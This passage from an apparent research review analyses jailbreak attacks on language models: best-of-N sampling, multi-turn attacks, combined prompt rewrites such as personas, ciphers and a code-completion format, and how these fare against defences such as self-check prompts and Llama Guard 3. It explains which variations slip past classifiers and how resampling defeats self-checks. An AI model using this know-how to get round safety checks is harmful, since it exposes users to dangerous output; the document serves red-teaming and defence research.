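| Attack and target | One message | Messages compared | Ceiling for independent repeats | Conversation |
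|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAdv, Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | up to 5 | 88% | 86% |
| PsychJail, Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | up to 2 | 89% | 78% |
| PsychJail, Gemma 2 9B | 64% | up to 2 | 87% | 80% |
| PsychJail, Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | up to 2 | 91% | 90% |
| PsychJail, Mistral 7B | 63% | up to 2 | 86% | 91% |

Only the result on Mistral 7B exceeds the ceiling. The first message succeeded on 63% of all requests, and the second succeeded on 76% of the rest. If the attempts were independent repeats, the second rate should be no higher than the first, because the easiest requests tend to succeed first and drop out. The difference is probably too large to be chance. The attacking model may have used the reply to improve its second message, the conversation history may have made the target more likely to comply, or the first message may have served partly as preparation for the second.

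Conversations have a much clearer advantage over random alterations. Crescendo reached a 79% success rate on GPT-4o within 10 interactions, or 67% under strict judging. Interpolation from the results of Hughes and colleagues suggests that plain best-of-N sampling on GPT-4o would need about 1,900 attempts to reach 79% and about 480 to reach 67%. Crescendo is therefore about 190 times as sample-efficient, or 50 times under strict judging. Both ratios are rough because the two studies used different judges and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o.

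This gain remains when every message is counted, but it comes from the whole attack, including a capable model that writes the prompts. The evidence doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if that model used the same 10 messages for separate requests. Perhaps very little would remain on easily broken models such as Qwen2.5 7B, where a good single-prompt attack already matches or beats several conversational ones. On gpt-oss-20b, the gap between single-prompt and conversational attacks is wide enough that conversation probably adds something beyond extra attempts. Much of the advantage that ActorBreaker and X-Teaming get from larger budgets comes from being allowed to start again.

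## When combining two methods helps and when it does not

Adding a prefix improved best-of-N sampling in all nine of Hughes and colleagues' comparisons, but a suffix that Anil and colleagues had optimized for a prompt without examples made little difference when added to a long many-shot prompt. Tests of many combinations suggest that most pairs of simple prompt changes do no better than the stronger change alone, though a few combinations succeed on requests where a defence blocks either part used alone.

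### Comparing a combination with its parts

Let s₀ be the success rate of the plain request, s_A and s_B the rates of two methods used separately, and s_AB the rate of both together. The combination is additive if its gain over the plain request equals the sum of the two separate gains:

s_AB = s_A + s_B − s₀

The table shows the possible outcomes when plain requests succeed 5% of the time, method A 15% and method B 25%.

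| Outcome | Success rate of the combination |
|---|---|
| Worse than the better part | below 25% |
| No better than the better part | 25% |
| Better than both parts, but less than additive | between 25% and 35% |
| Additive | 35% |
| More than additive | above 35% |

All four rates need to come from the same requests, judge and number of attempts. That includes the rate for plain requests, because repetition alone can make many of them succeed. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) gave plain requests as many attempts as each attack. On Vicuna, an older open model, 94 of 100 plain requests succeeded within 36 attempts each.

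On newer models, some well-known attacks did worse than plain requests. Luo and Han tested three persona prompts, which tell the model to play a character without restrictions. With five attempts per request, each persona prompt succeeded on at most one of the 100 requests on GPT-4o and on Claude Sonnet 4, while plain requests succeeded on seven and five. A combination that includes a persona could therefore do better than the persona alone and still do worse than the plain request.

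Records of real attacks can't replace a controlled comparison. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), most of the annotated jailbreak conversations combined several techniques. The persona prompt DAN, which combines a fictional scenario with conflicting goals, succeeded in 7 of 22 cases (32%), compared with 15% of conversations that used impersonation or fictional scenarios and 12% of those that used conflicting goals. The combined effect looks more than additive, but 22 cases are few, and the people who used DAN may have chosen easier requests or tried harder. DAN was also one of the three personas that failed on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

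An attacker who knows two methods can use them separately instead of combining them. Suppose five attempts with method A break 15% of requests and five with method B break 25%. Splitting ten attempts evenly between them could break up to 40% if the two methods work on different requests. In that case, a combined attack that broke 30% in ten attempts would be worse than splitting the attempts, even if it beat ten attempts with either method alone.

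This comparison matters in practice. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, collected 20 reversible ways of disguising text, such as ciphers and reversed words. Many of them worked poorly alone, but trying all 20 on each request broke far more requests than the best single one. Huang then chained several disguises at random and made 25 attempts per request, each with a new chain. This broke 84% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88% on GPT-4o, about as many as the 20 single disguises had broken side by side. A random chain was therefore no stronger than a typical single disguise. Its advantage is that chaining produces thousands of new variations, so the attacker doesn't run out after 20 attempts. (Huang used GPT-4o mini as the judge, whereas Hughes and colleagues also read the flagged responses, so the success rates aren't comparable with theirs.)

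Combining a method with repeated sampling can look much more than additive even if the two don't interact, because repeated sampling adds attempts instead of changing the prompt. Suppose a plain request succeeds 0.1% of the time and a new format raises that to 3%. One attempt in the new format then succeeds 3% of the time, and 100 plain attempts produce at least one success 10% of the time. But 100 attempts in the new format do so 95% of the time, far more than the sum of the two, even though the format still makes each attempt 30 times as likely to succeed. The useful comparison is between 100 attempts in the new format and 100 plain ones.

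### Most pairs of simple changes do not beat their parts

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 common ways of rewriting a harmful request, including translation, ciphers, role-play and fictional scenarios. A language model carried out each rewrite. Because the order of two rewrites may matter, they applied all 132 ordered pairs to 520 requests from AdvBench and sent the results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model.

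Of the 12 changes, only fictional scenarios were strong on their own, succeeding on 47 to 70% of requests, depending on the model. The other 11 averaged about 3% on GPT-4 Turbo, 7% on DeepSeek and 10% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

To count as a success, a pair had to meet two conditions. Both changes had to be recognisable in enough of the final prompts, because a pair in which one change erases the other is a single method. The pair also had to succeed more often than either change alone. Bugnot and colleagues report that about half of the pairs met the first condition, but they had set the threshold at the median pair, so about half would have met it whatever the data. On DeepSeek, the median pair preserved both changes in only 134 of 520 prompts.

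Depending on the model, between 5 and 14% of the 132 pairs (about 7 to 18 pairs) met both conditions. Among the pairs that met the first condition, roughly 10 to 28% also met the second. No pair beat both of its component methods on all three models.

Some combinations failed because one of the changes was lost. Disguising characters first, for example, usually left text that the next rewrite could not build on. Other combinations kept both changes but rarely worked. When the researchers combined an instruction to ignore earlier rules with translation, encryption, paraphrasing or disguised characters, both changes remained in an average of 338 prompts, but only 0.76% of those prompts succeeded.

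Fictional scenarios show why the choice of baseline matters. Putting a weak request into a fictional scenario raised its success rate considerably, which looks like a gain if the weak method is the only comparison. But the fictional scenario worked better without the weak method. Using the scenario first and the weaker change second generally lowered the success rate further. (The paper is inconsistent here: one table marks false claims followed by a fictional scenario as a gain on all three models, contrary to the text.)

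The pairs that worked varied by model. Adding example exchanges after a translation, a false claim or a flawed argument helped on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4 Turbo.

The count of 7 to 18 may be too high. A pair qualified by beating its parts by any margin, and some may have done so by chance. On GPT-4 Turbo, for example, paraphrasing succeeded 0.2% of the time and the instruction to ignore earlier rules never did, so that pair needed only two harmful responses to qualify. A pair could also qualify with a success rate lower than the sum of its parts' rates. False claims succeeded on 9.8% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and flawed arguments on 13.9%. A combination that reached 15% would qualify, although trying the two methods separately could succeed on up to 23.7% of requests.

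The researchers chained the rewrites mechanically, without adjusting either one to suit the other, so a skilled attacker would probably find more pairs that work. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the rate for a pair covers only the prompts that kept both changes, while the rates for single changes cover all 520. If the prompts that kept both changes came from easier or harder requests than average, the comparison is biased.

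Each result also describes a single attempt. If every request had even a 0.76% chance of success, 100 independent attempts at each would break 53% of them. The experiment doesn't show how the pairs would rank after many attempts, when the number of requests with some chance of success matters more than the average chance.

### Combinations chosen by an expert

The models in that experiment are old, but *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations on the leading models of July 2026. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, collected 67 techniques, including ways of framing a request, personas, encodings and follow-up messages. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester wrote another 500 by hand. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researchers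 called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On the two vulnerable models, an expert combination was 12 times as likely to be universal as a random one in one case and 26 times as likely in the other. The expert kept reusing a small set of techniques. In the random combinations, the five techniques that the expert used most often relative to random choice all raised the average success rate, while five that the expert left out made almost no difference or lowered it. Some techniques helped on both models and in every area, while others helped or hurt depending on the case.

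These averages show which techniques are useful but not which ones depend on each other, because a technique can raise the success rate of every combination by the same amount without interacting with the other techniques. To detect an interaction, a tester would have to compare particular pairs with each of their techniques used alone, as Bugnot and colleagues did.

The expert and random search had their highest success rates on the same models and in the same subject areas. Across the ten combinations of vulnerable model and subject area, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on existing weak points more effective but did not uncover new ones.

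None of the 1,000 random draws produced a universal combination for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is encouraging but limited evidence. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000, and the researchers excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), adaptive attacks worked best on both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, while a family of fixed transformations hardly ever worked.

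Software can also learn to choose combinations. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that a system trained by reinforcement learning substantially outperformed random combination, even on models it had not trained against. So a method for finding good combinations may carry over to a new model even if individual pairs do not.

### A combination that breaks a defence

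The combinations described so far were mostly tested on models with only their developers' built-in safeguards. Zhang and colleagues tested their repeated code-completion prompt against added defences, making 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests.

Without a defence, the code format succeeded on 95 of the 100 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 96 on Qwen2.5 7B and 97 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 89, 92 and 62 for random alterations. By this measure the two attacks look almost equally strong on Llama and Qwen, but the code format typically needs one or two attempts and random alterations need more than ten.

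The SAGE paper reports that its self-check defence stops 99% of attacks on average. Here, SAGE stopped nearly all attempts when each part of the attack was used alone.

| Model | Code format, 1 attempt | Random alterations, 100 attempts | Code format, 100 attempts | Code format, 100 attempts, useful answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 3% | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.8% | 0% | 22% | 8% |
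| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 0% | 15% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the combination as 9 to 68 times as effective as the sum of its parts. This ratio overstates the interaction because it compares 100 attempts in the code format with only one. As in the earlier example, repeating any attack that occasionally succeeds will produce a large ratio. A fairer comparison, with 100 attempts for each format, is possible for Llama. Under SAGE, the plain format broke 7 requests and the code format broke 60 more than that.

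The last column of the table counts only requests that received an operationally useful answer, meaning one with specific materials, quantities or steps. A language model graded every response the judge had marked as a success. On Llama, 53% of these responses had structure but no substance, 35% were partly useful and 12% were useful.

With the stricter count, the combination still clearly beats either method alone on Llama. The evidence on Qwen is too weak to tell, and the single request counted on Gemma is consistent with no useful answers. The looser count is also unstable on Gemma, where a repeat run succeeded on 8 requests instead of 15. On Llama and Qwen, about the same share of successes were useful with and without SAGE, so the defence reduced the number of harmful answers without making the remaining ones less useful.

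SAGE worked less well on Llama because Llama often did not act on its own assessment. In a later round of the experiment, when SAGE told the models to check the request, Qwen and Gemma openly refused 97% of the time. Llama refused 33% of the time and otherwise tended to write out the analysis as if that were the task. Requiring an explicit verdict at the end of the analysis weakened the defence on all four models tested, although the researchers had predicted that it would help. On Qwen, the number of broken requests rose from 22 to 86.

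### Format against the self-check, variation against the classifier

The code attack uses an unusual format and sends the same prompt every time, while ordinary best-of-N sampling keeps the request's format and sends a different prompt each time. To separate the effects of format and variation, Zhang and colleagues tested two more attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, one that sends the plain request 100 times and one that sends 100 paraphrases of the request in the code format. They also tested a different kind of defence, Llama Guard 3, a separate model that reads each prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. The table shows how many of the 100 requests each attack succeeded on within 100 attempts.

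| Format of the request | Prompt | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | same every time | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain, random alterations | different every time | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Plain, paraphrased | different every time | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Code | same every time | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Code, paraphrased | different every time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

The code format defeated SAGE, raising the number of broken requests from 7 to 67 when the prompt stayed the same (the 95% interval for the difference is 49 to 70). Paraphrasing the code version added 7 more, which could be chance.

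Varying the prompts defeated Llama Guard 3. Paraphrasing the code version raised the number of successful requests from 13 to 57, an increase of 44 (interval 34 to 54). Once the prompts varied, the code format added only 5 requests, which could be due to chance.

The Llama Guard 3 results let us test whether the gains from the two methods add up. From a baseline of 5 broken requests, the code format alone added 8 and paraphrasing alone added 47, so we would expect 60 for the two together if the gains were additive. Together they broke 57, which is roughly additive and barely better than the 52 from paraphrasing alone. Without a defence, the same calculation gives an impossible 112 broken requests out of 100. When each method already breaks most requests, comparing success rates can't show whether the two would reinforce each other on harder ones.

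Llama Guard 3 is vulnerable to varied prompts because it usually classifies the same prompt the same way. In the code format with a fixed prompt, 86 requests never got past the classifier in 100 attempts and 10 got past every time. Repeating a prompt therefore gives the attacker more answers from the target model but hardly any new chances to get past the classifier. Random alterations got only 2.6% of prompts through, compared with 13.2% for the code format, but they got at least one version of 53 requests through, compared with 14.

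To succeed, an attack must get past the classifier and then get the target model to comply. Random alterations got 53 requests past the classifier, but only 16 of them led to a harmful answer. The code format got 14 requests through, and 13 of them led to a harmful answer.

The kind of variation matters as well. Random alterations got 93 requests past another classifier, WildGuard, while paraphrases got 67 past it. Against Llama Guard 3, random alterations got 53 through and paraphrases got 86. Both attacks used about 100 different prompts per request, so the number of versions alone doesn't predict the result. The prompts have to differ in some feature that affects the classifier's verdict. A tester can measure this by counting how many requests get through, without generating or judging any answers.

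Zhang and colleagues tried to defend against random alterations by standardising capitals, spaces and special characters before classifying the text. All 100 versions of each request remained different afterwards, because the standardising did not undo the scrambled spelling.

### When the attacker can resample the verdict

Under SAGE, the target model gives its safety verdict and its answer in a single response. Each attempt therefore produces a new verdict, so an attacker can repeat the same prompt until the model happens to judge it harmless.

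Zhang and colleagues estimated how much this helps the attacker by comparing attacks at temperature 1 with attacks at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. They also tested SelfDefend, which sends much the same question about the request to a separate model that always runs at temperature 0. The table shows the number of requests broken in 100 attempts with the code format, first at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0. The researchers had corrected the mistake in their template by then, so the SAGE figures differ slightly from those above.

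| Model | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the randomness cut the number of broken requests by 73% with SAGE, 38% with SelfDefend and 14% with no defence. On all four models, temperature affected SAGE the most, though on the 70B model the difference between SAGE and SelfDefend could be chance. Temperature also affects how readily a model complies, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate its effect on the verdict, but the undefended results partly control for this.

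Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers screen requests in a separate step that gives the same verdict each time a request is repeated. Their results support this as a way to limit what an attacker gains from repetition, but it does not necessarily stop more attacks overall. At temperature 1, SAGE lost fewer requests to attacks than SelfDefend on Qwen and Gemma. A separate check also takes extra time and computation and may block harmless requests. The researchers did not measure any of these effects.

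Testing a defence with one attempt per request can hide these differences. On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and Llama Guard 3 stopped 95.6%, but after 100 attempts per request, attacks had succeeded on 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against Llama Guard 3. SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases the request several times and takes a vote on the responses, cut the success rate of single attempts on Llama from 50% to 33%. After 100 attempts, the code format had still succeeded on 93 requests, compared with 95 without the defence.

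Combining a self-check (SAGE) with a separate classifier (Llama Guard 3) looks promising because they fail to different attacks. The fixed code prompt succeeded on 67 requests against SAGE and 13 against Llama Guard 3, while random alterations succeeded on 3 against SAGE and 16 against Llama Guard 3. But the paraphrased code version succeeded on 74 requests against SAGE and 57 against Llama Guard 3, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it against both defences at once. At least 31 of the same requests must have failed under both defences when each was used alone. A stacked defence might still protect many of them, since a single attempt would have to get past both.

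Luo and Han tested stacked defences, giving each type of attack a fixed number of attempts. They found that well-chosen stacks greatly reduced attack success with little loss of quality on ordinary requests.

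## How a combined attack changes the shape of the success curve

Adding either of two methods to an attack can save the same number of attempts at one success rate but very different numbers at another, depending on which requests each method helps. A method that helps all requests equally shifts the whole curve towards fewer attempts. A method that helps hard requests more makes the failure rate fall faster with more attempts. If a method gives even the hardest request a real chance of success on every attempt, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially.

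### A shift and a change of exponent

If an added method multiplies every request's per-attempt success probability by ten, the sample efficiency gain is about ten at every target success rate. (Probabilities are capped at 1, but the requests this affects would have succeeded within a few attempts anyway.) If the original failure rate after N attempts is N^(−0.4), adding the method changes it to (10N)^(−0.4), or about 0.40·N^(−0.4), which has the same exponent.

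Suppose the method replaces each request's success probability with its square root. A request that succeeded once in 100 attempts now succeeds once in 10, a tenfold improvement, while one that succeeded once in 10,000 now succeeds once in 100, which is hundredfold. Under a power law with exponent α, the share of requests with a success probability below a small value x is proportional to x^α. After the change, a request is below x only if it was below x² before, so the share becomes proportional to x^(2α) and the exponent doubles.

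If the failure rate after N attempts is exactly N^(−α), an attacker needs (1/(1 − s))^(1/α) attempts to reach a success rate of s. The table compares three values of α with the tenfold shift.

| Target success rate | α = 0.4 | α = 0.4, every probability ×10 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 316 | 32 | 46 | 18 |
| 95% | 1,789 | 179 | 147 | 42 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,154 | 316 |

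Raising α from 0.4 to 0.8 gives a sample efficiency gain of 18 at a 90% target, 42 at 95% and 316 at 99%.

The exponent can also fall if the added method mainly helps with requests that were already easy. The combined attack then starts well ahead, but its lead shrinks and may disappear. Feng and colleagues saw a lead reverse between two separate attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. ADV-LLM started ahead of random text changes, but after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 75% of requests, while random text changes had succeeded on 93%.

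### Telling a shift from a steeper curve

A pure shift can look like a change of exponent. In the earlier example, three equal groups of requests have success probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the average failure rate falls from 75% to 42%, an exponent of 0.25. If a prefix multiplies all three probabilities by ten, the failure rate over the same range falls from 42% to 12%, an exponent of 0.53. The fitted exponent more than doubles, even though the prefix multiplies every probability by the same factor, because the shift moves a steeper part of the same curve into the measured range.

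This complicates Hughes and colleagues' finding that, on logarithmic axes, random alterations gave a steeper line than resampling the unaltered request on every model they tested. They compared the two over the same 500 attempts, so the steeper line could come from a shift in the curve, a higher exponent or both. A fairer comparison would match the curves at equal success rates.

The published results for prefixes allow a rough version of that comparison. The table gives the average exponent of the failure rate for text attacks. The exponent for the plain attack covers 250 to 6,000 attempts. The exponent for the combined attack, which adds the prefix, covers the attempts from when it matched the plain attack's final success rate up to 6,000.

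| Model | Plain attack | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.09 |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, a shift of the curve toward fewer attempts could explain most of the difference in the exponent. The plain attack's exponent was already rising slowly, and the combined attack covers success rates that the plain attack would have reached only with far more attempts. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the exponent seems to increase too much for a shift to explain, so the prefix probably helped hard requests more than easy ones.

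On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the curve became flatter. The prefix seems to have helped a lot with some requests but left many of the hard ones almost as hard. The 17-fold gain on this model applies at a success rate of 45%. The combined attack finished at 57%. If the plain attack's most recent exponent (0.15) held, it would reach that rate after about 30,000 attempts, and the gain there would be only about fivefold.

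Each exponent is estimated from only two points on its curve, and the experiment's early stopping also flattens the curves at high N. Still, the estimates are enough to show that adding a prefix doesn't always change the exponent in the same way.

Biroli measured more directly how a stronger attack affects easy and hard requests, by adding six amounts of noise to the same 100 requests on Qwen2.5 3B. Increasing the noise by about 60% from the lowest level made a typical request 29 times as likely to succeed. If the requests kept their order of difficulty, his fitted averages and spreads imply that success became 62 times as likely for a request one standard deviation harder than average, and 13 times as likely for one that was one standard deviation easier. The added noise therefore changed the shape of the curve as well as shifting it. Adding still more noise helped little, because the responses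 began to lose coherence.

Some of this narrowing may come from Granite Guardian's false positives, which make the hardest requests look easier than they are. For the 20 hardest requests in a separate long attack on the same model, Biroli read 97 responses that Granite Guardian had flagged and the HarmBench classifier had not, and found that only two were harmful.

Biroli's model implies that, for the same average difficulty on a logarithmic scale, a wider spread of difficulty across requests makes a language model weaker against short attacks but stronger against long ones, because a few extremely hard requests still fail after many attempts. An attack that narrows the spread removes this protection against long attacks.

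### When no request is close to zero

If an added method raises the success rate on every request to at least 1% per attempt, it removes the very hard requests that a power law depends on. The failure rate after N attempts is then at most 0.99^N, which is 37% at 100 attempts, 5% at 300 and 0.004% at 1,000. Under a power law with α = 0.4, the attack would still fail on 6% of requests after 1,000 attempts.

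Schaeffer and colleagues worked out one such case, in which success probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lower limit a and an upper limit. The failure rate after N attempts is eventually proportional to (1 − a)^N/N, an exponential multiplied by a power of N.

Halder and colleagues proved a general version in June 2026. Their theorem concerns the probability that a single response is safe, which varies from one request or context to another. It assumes that this probability has a highest value, e^(−μ), and that the share of requests within a small relative distance ε of that value is proportional to ε^ν. For large N, the failure rate is then

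failure rate ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN)

where C is a constant. The proof is short. The chance that a request survives N attempts is its safe probability raised to the power N. Dividing every safe probability by the highest one takes out a common factor of e^(−μN), and the remaining average is the same one that produces an ordinary power law.

The shape of the curve depends on μ. If μ = 0, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the exponential factor disappears, and ν is the usual scaling exponent. If μ > 0, an attack on even the safest request succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−μ), which is about μ when μ is small.

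A small μ can go unnoticed until a tester has made many attempts. The measured exponent at N attempts is ν + μN. With ν = 0.4 and μ = 0.001, it is 0.41 at 10 attempts, 0.5 at 100 and 1.4 at 1,000, so a tester who stopped at 100 would see something close to an ordinary power law. With C = 1, this curve reaches a 95% success rate after about 506 attempts, compared with 1,789 if μ were 0, and 99% after about 1,640, compared with 100,000. The number of attempts needed therefore falls by a factor of less than 4 at 95% and about 61 at 99%.

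### The tests with injected text

Halder and colleagues argue that adding optimized text to a request can take a model from μ = 0 to μ above zero. They call this prompt injection, although the attacker adds the text to their own request. They compared plain requests with requests containing text from two automated searches, GCG and AutoDAN. The targets included instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models, with Mistral 7B as the judge. According to their abstract, the main trends held for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and for requests from both AdvBench and HarmBench.

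Without injected text, the failure rate fell roughly as a power of N, but adding the text made the curve bend downwards on logarithmic axes, as expected from the exponential factor. For Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers also plotted the safe probabilities of individual AdvBench requests. GCG text shifted the upper end of that distribution, which is the part their theorem depends on.

On the stronger model Halder and colleagues tested, an OpenAI model they label GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve stayed approximately straight under attack, so success kept its slow polynomial growth. On Llama 3.2 3B, however, it departed substantially from a straight line. They conclude that the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

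That seems plausible, but the comparison can't show whether the model was stronger or the attack was weaker. GCG needs access to a model's internals, which OpenAI doesn't provide, so the text used on OpenAI's model was presumably found some other way and may have suited it less well. A straight line also doesn't prove that μ is zero, because a small μ bends the curve only after many attempts.

The researchers use a model from the physics of disordered magnets to explain why injected text might have this effect. In the model, possible responses are strings of two symbols that fall into clusters, and some of the most probable clusters count as unsafe. Injected text acts like a magnetic field that pulls responses towards the unsafe clusters. A short injected text corresponds to a weak field, under which some requests remain almost perfectly safe and the failure rate still follows a power law.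 A long one corresponds to a strong field, under which every request has some chance of an unsafe response and the failure rate falls exponentially. This shows that a simple mechanism could produce both laws, but it doesn't establish whether language models work this way.

### Biroli's objection

Biroli argues that an exponential tail may reflect the size of the test set. A set of P requests has an average failure rate of

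(1/P)·[(1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + … + (1 − p_P)^N]

where p₁ to p_P are the success probabilities. If all of them are above zero, the request with the smallest one eventually outlasts the rest. From then on, the average is close to that request's own failure rate divided by P, which falls exponentially. This happens in any finite set, even one drawn at random from a population that follows a perfect power law.

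Biroli calls the number of attempts at which the exponential tail begins the resolution budget, and estimates it as 1 divided by the success probability of the hardest request. For his 400 AdvBench requests on Qwen2.5 3B, it was about 111 attempts when Granite Guardian was the judge. Beyond that, the measured exponent rose from about 2 to about 100. When the stricter HarmBench classifier judged the same responses, no exponential tail appeared, because the resolution budget was more than the 10,000 attempts he made. From his fitted law, he estimates it at about 20,000.

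Biroli's comparison of random subsets supports this explanation. The exponential tail began later in larger subsets, which usually contain a harder request. If the tail came from a minimum success probability shared by the whole population, adding requests would eventually stop delaying it.

The theorem still holds despite this objection. A finite test set is the special case ν = 0, in which one request, a fixed share 1/P of the set, has the highest safe probability. The theorem correctly predicts an exponential tail in this case, so we can't conclude from such a tail alone that injected text has raised the attack's chance of success above some minimum for every request in the wider population.

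Test-set size could explain why the tail appears only with injected text. If the failure rate is N^(−α), only about one of 159 requests will still have failed every time after 159^(1/α) attempts, which is roughly 320,000 attempts when α = 0.4 and 565 when α = 0.8. A tester who made 10,000 attempts would therefore see a plain power law for the weaker attack and an exponential tail for the stronger one, although neither has a minimum success probability.

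If dozens of requests are still unbroken when the curve turns exponential, a single hardest request can't be the cause of that shape. Biroli applied a similar rule to Qwen2.5 7B, where no single request accounted for more than half of the remaining failure rate up to 5,000 attempts.

A rising exponent could also bend the curve. In Biroli's log-normal model, the exponent rises faster when requests are more similar in difficulty. The narrower spread of difficulty he measured with added noise would make it rise about nine times as fast. Over a limited range, the resulting curve could easily be mistaken for an exponential.

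Judging errors can also create a false minimum success rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses to every request, each request appears to succeed at least 1% of the time, and the measured failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts even if the model never gives a harmful answer. On Biroli's 20 hardest requests, Granite Guardian's false-flag rate was about 1.4%, enough to explain a resolution budget near 100. Tests with injected text could have the same problem, because optimized text that makes responses stranger might raise the false-flag rate.

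Even so, Biroli's experiments don't refute the result of Halder and colleagues. His long attacks used random noise, and his model excludes searches such as GCG and AutoDAN, the two methods behind that result. The arithmetic of finite sets applies to any fixed text followed by independent attempts, but his evidence about when the tail begins and how difficulty varies may not carry over to those searches. His evidence supports only what he claims, which is that the reported change is consistent with an effect of test-set size.

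### An experiment that could decide

Larger test sets could help distinguish the two explanations. A tester could choose the injected text using one collection of requests, then apply it unchanged to nested sets of 100, 400 and 1,600 new requests. The tester would also need to run the same requests without the text and with shorter text. If injection creates a true minimum, the success probability of the hardest request should stop falling as the set grows, and the curve should become exponential at about the same N in the larger sets. If there is no minimum, that transition should keep moving to higher N. Under a power law with α = 0.8, each fourfold increase in requests would raise the N at which it occurs nearly sixfold.

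Most of the sampling should go to the hardest requests. A request with a success probability of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of failing 3,000 times in a row, so that many failures would be good evidence that its true probability is lower. A tester could make 100 attempts at each of the 1,600 requests, then another 3,000 at each request that had no successes. If there were 80 of those, the total would be 400,000 attempts for each version of the attack, about a quarter of the number that Hughes and colleagues allowed for each model.

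People would have to read the flagged responses to the hardest requests, because those few labels determine whether a minimum appears. Repeating the experiment on two open models of different strength, with the attack text optimized separately for each, would also help show whether the straight line on OpenAI's model came from better safety training or a weaker attack.

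## What an attempt costs and what counts as a success

A one-line question and a prompt with 100 example exchanges each count as one attempt, although the model has to process far more text in the second case. A judge decides which attempts count as successes, and over thousands of attempts even a careful judge has many chances to be wrong.

### What an attacker pays for

An attacker's total cost for one request is

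cost per request = P/R + N·c

where P is the cost of preparation, such as finding a prefix, R is the number of requests that share it, N is the number of attempts made on this request and c is the cost of one attempt. That last cost covers the text the model reads, the text it writes and the judging of the response.

Hughes and colleagues published dollar costs for plain best-of-N sampling on text, covering the target model and the GPT-4o judge. They do not say whether the amounts are for one request or all 159, but they seem to be for all 159. The judge made up 95% of the cost on both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, yet the Gemini run cost nearly seven times as much. A total for all 159 would explain the difference, because sampling stops for each request once it succeeds, and far fewer requests to Gemini succeeded early. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates based on the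 published success rates, assuming the amounts cover all 159 requests.

| Model | Reported cost at N = 10,000 | Estimated attempts made | Estimated cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $321 | 150,000 | 0.2 cents |
| GPT-4o | $866 | 270,000 | 0.3 cents |
| Claude 3 Opus | $1,311 | 180,000 | 0.7 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $1,352 | 450,000 | 0.3 cents |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $2,167 | 720,000 | 0.3 cents |
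| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $3,428 | 930,000 | 0.4 cents |

At 0.3 cents each, 10,000 attempts at a single stubborn request would cost about $30. Hughes and colleagues report that 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 in total and broke about half of the requests. The $9 is probably too low. It is exactly a hundredth of the cost of 10,000 attempts per request, which assumes even spending throughout the run, but spending is higher during the first 100 attempts because most of the requests are still unbroken. By the same estimates, those 100 attempts per request would cost nearer $30, which is still cheap.

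These totals leave out preparation, the attacker's time and the risk of losing an account. If each attempt has a probability q of getting the account banned, and a new account costs B, the risk adds about q·B to the cost of an attempt. With invented values of q = 0.1% and B = $20, it adds 2 cents, several times the cost of the attempt itself. We can infer little about the real value of q from the experiment, because Anthropic supported the research with computing credits and an ordinary customer might lose access much sooner.

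### When fewer attempts save nothing

The many-shot prefix cut the attempts needed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. Leaving preparation aside, this saves tokens only if

tokens per combined attempt / tokens per plain attempt < 6,000/274 ≈ 22

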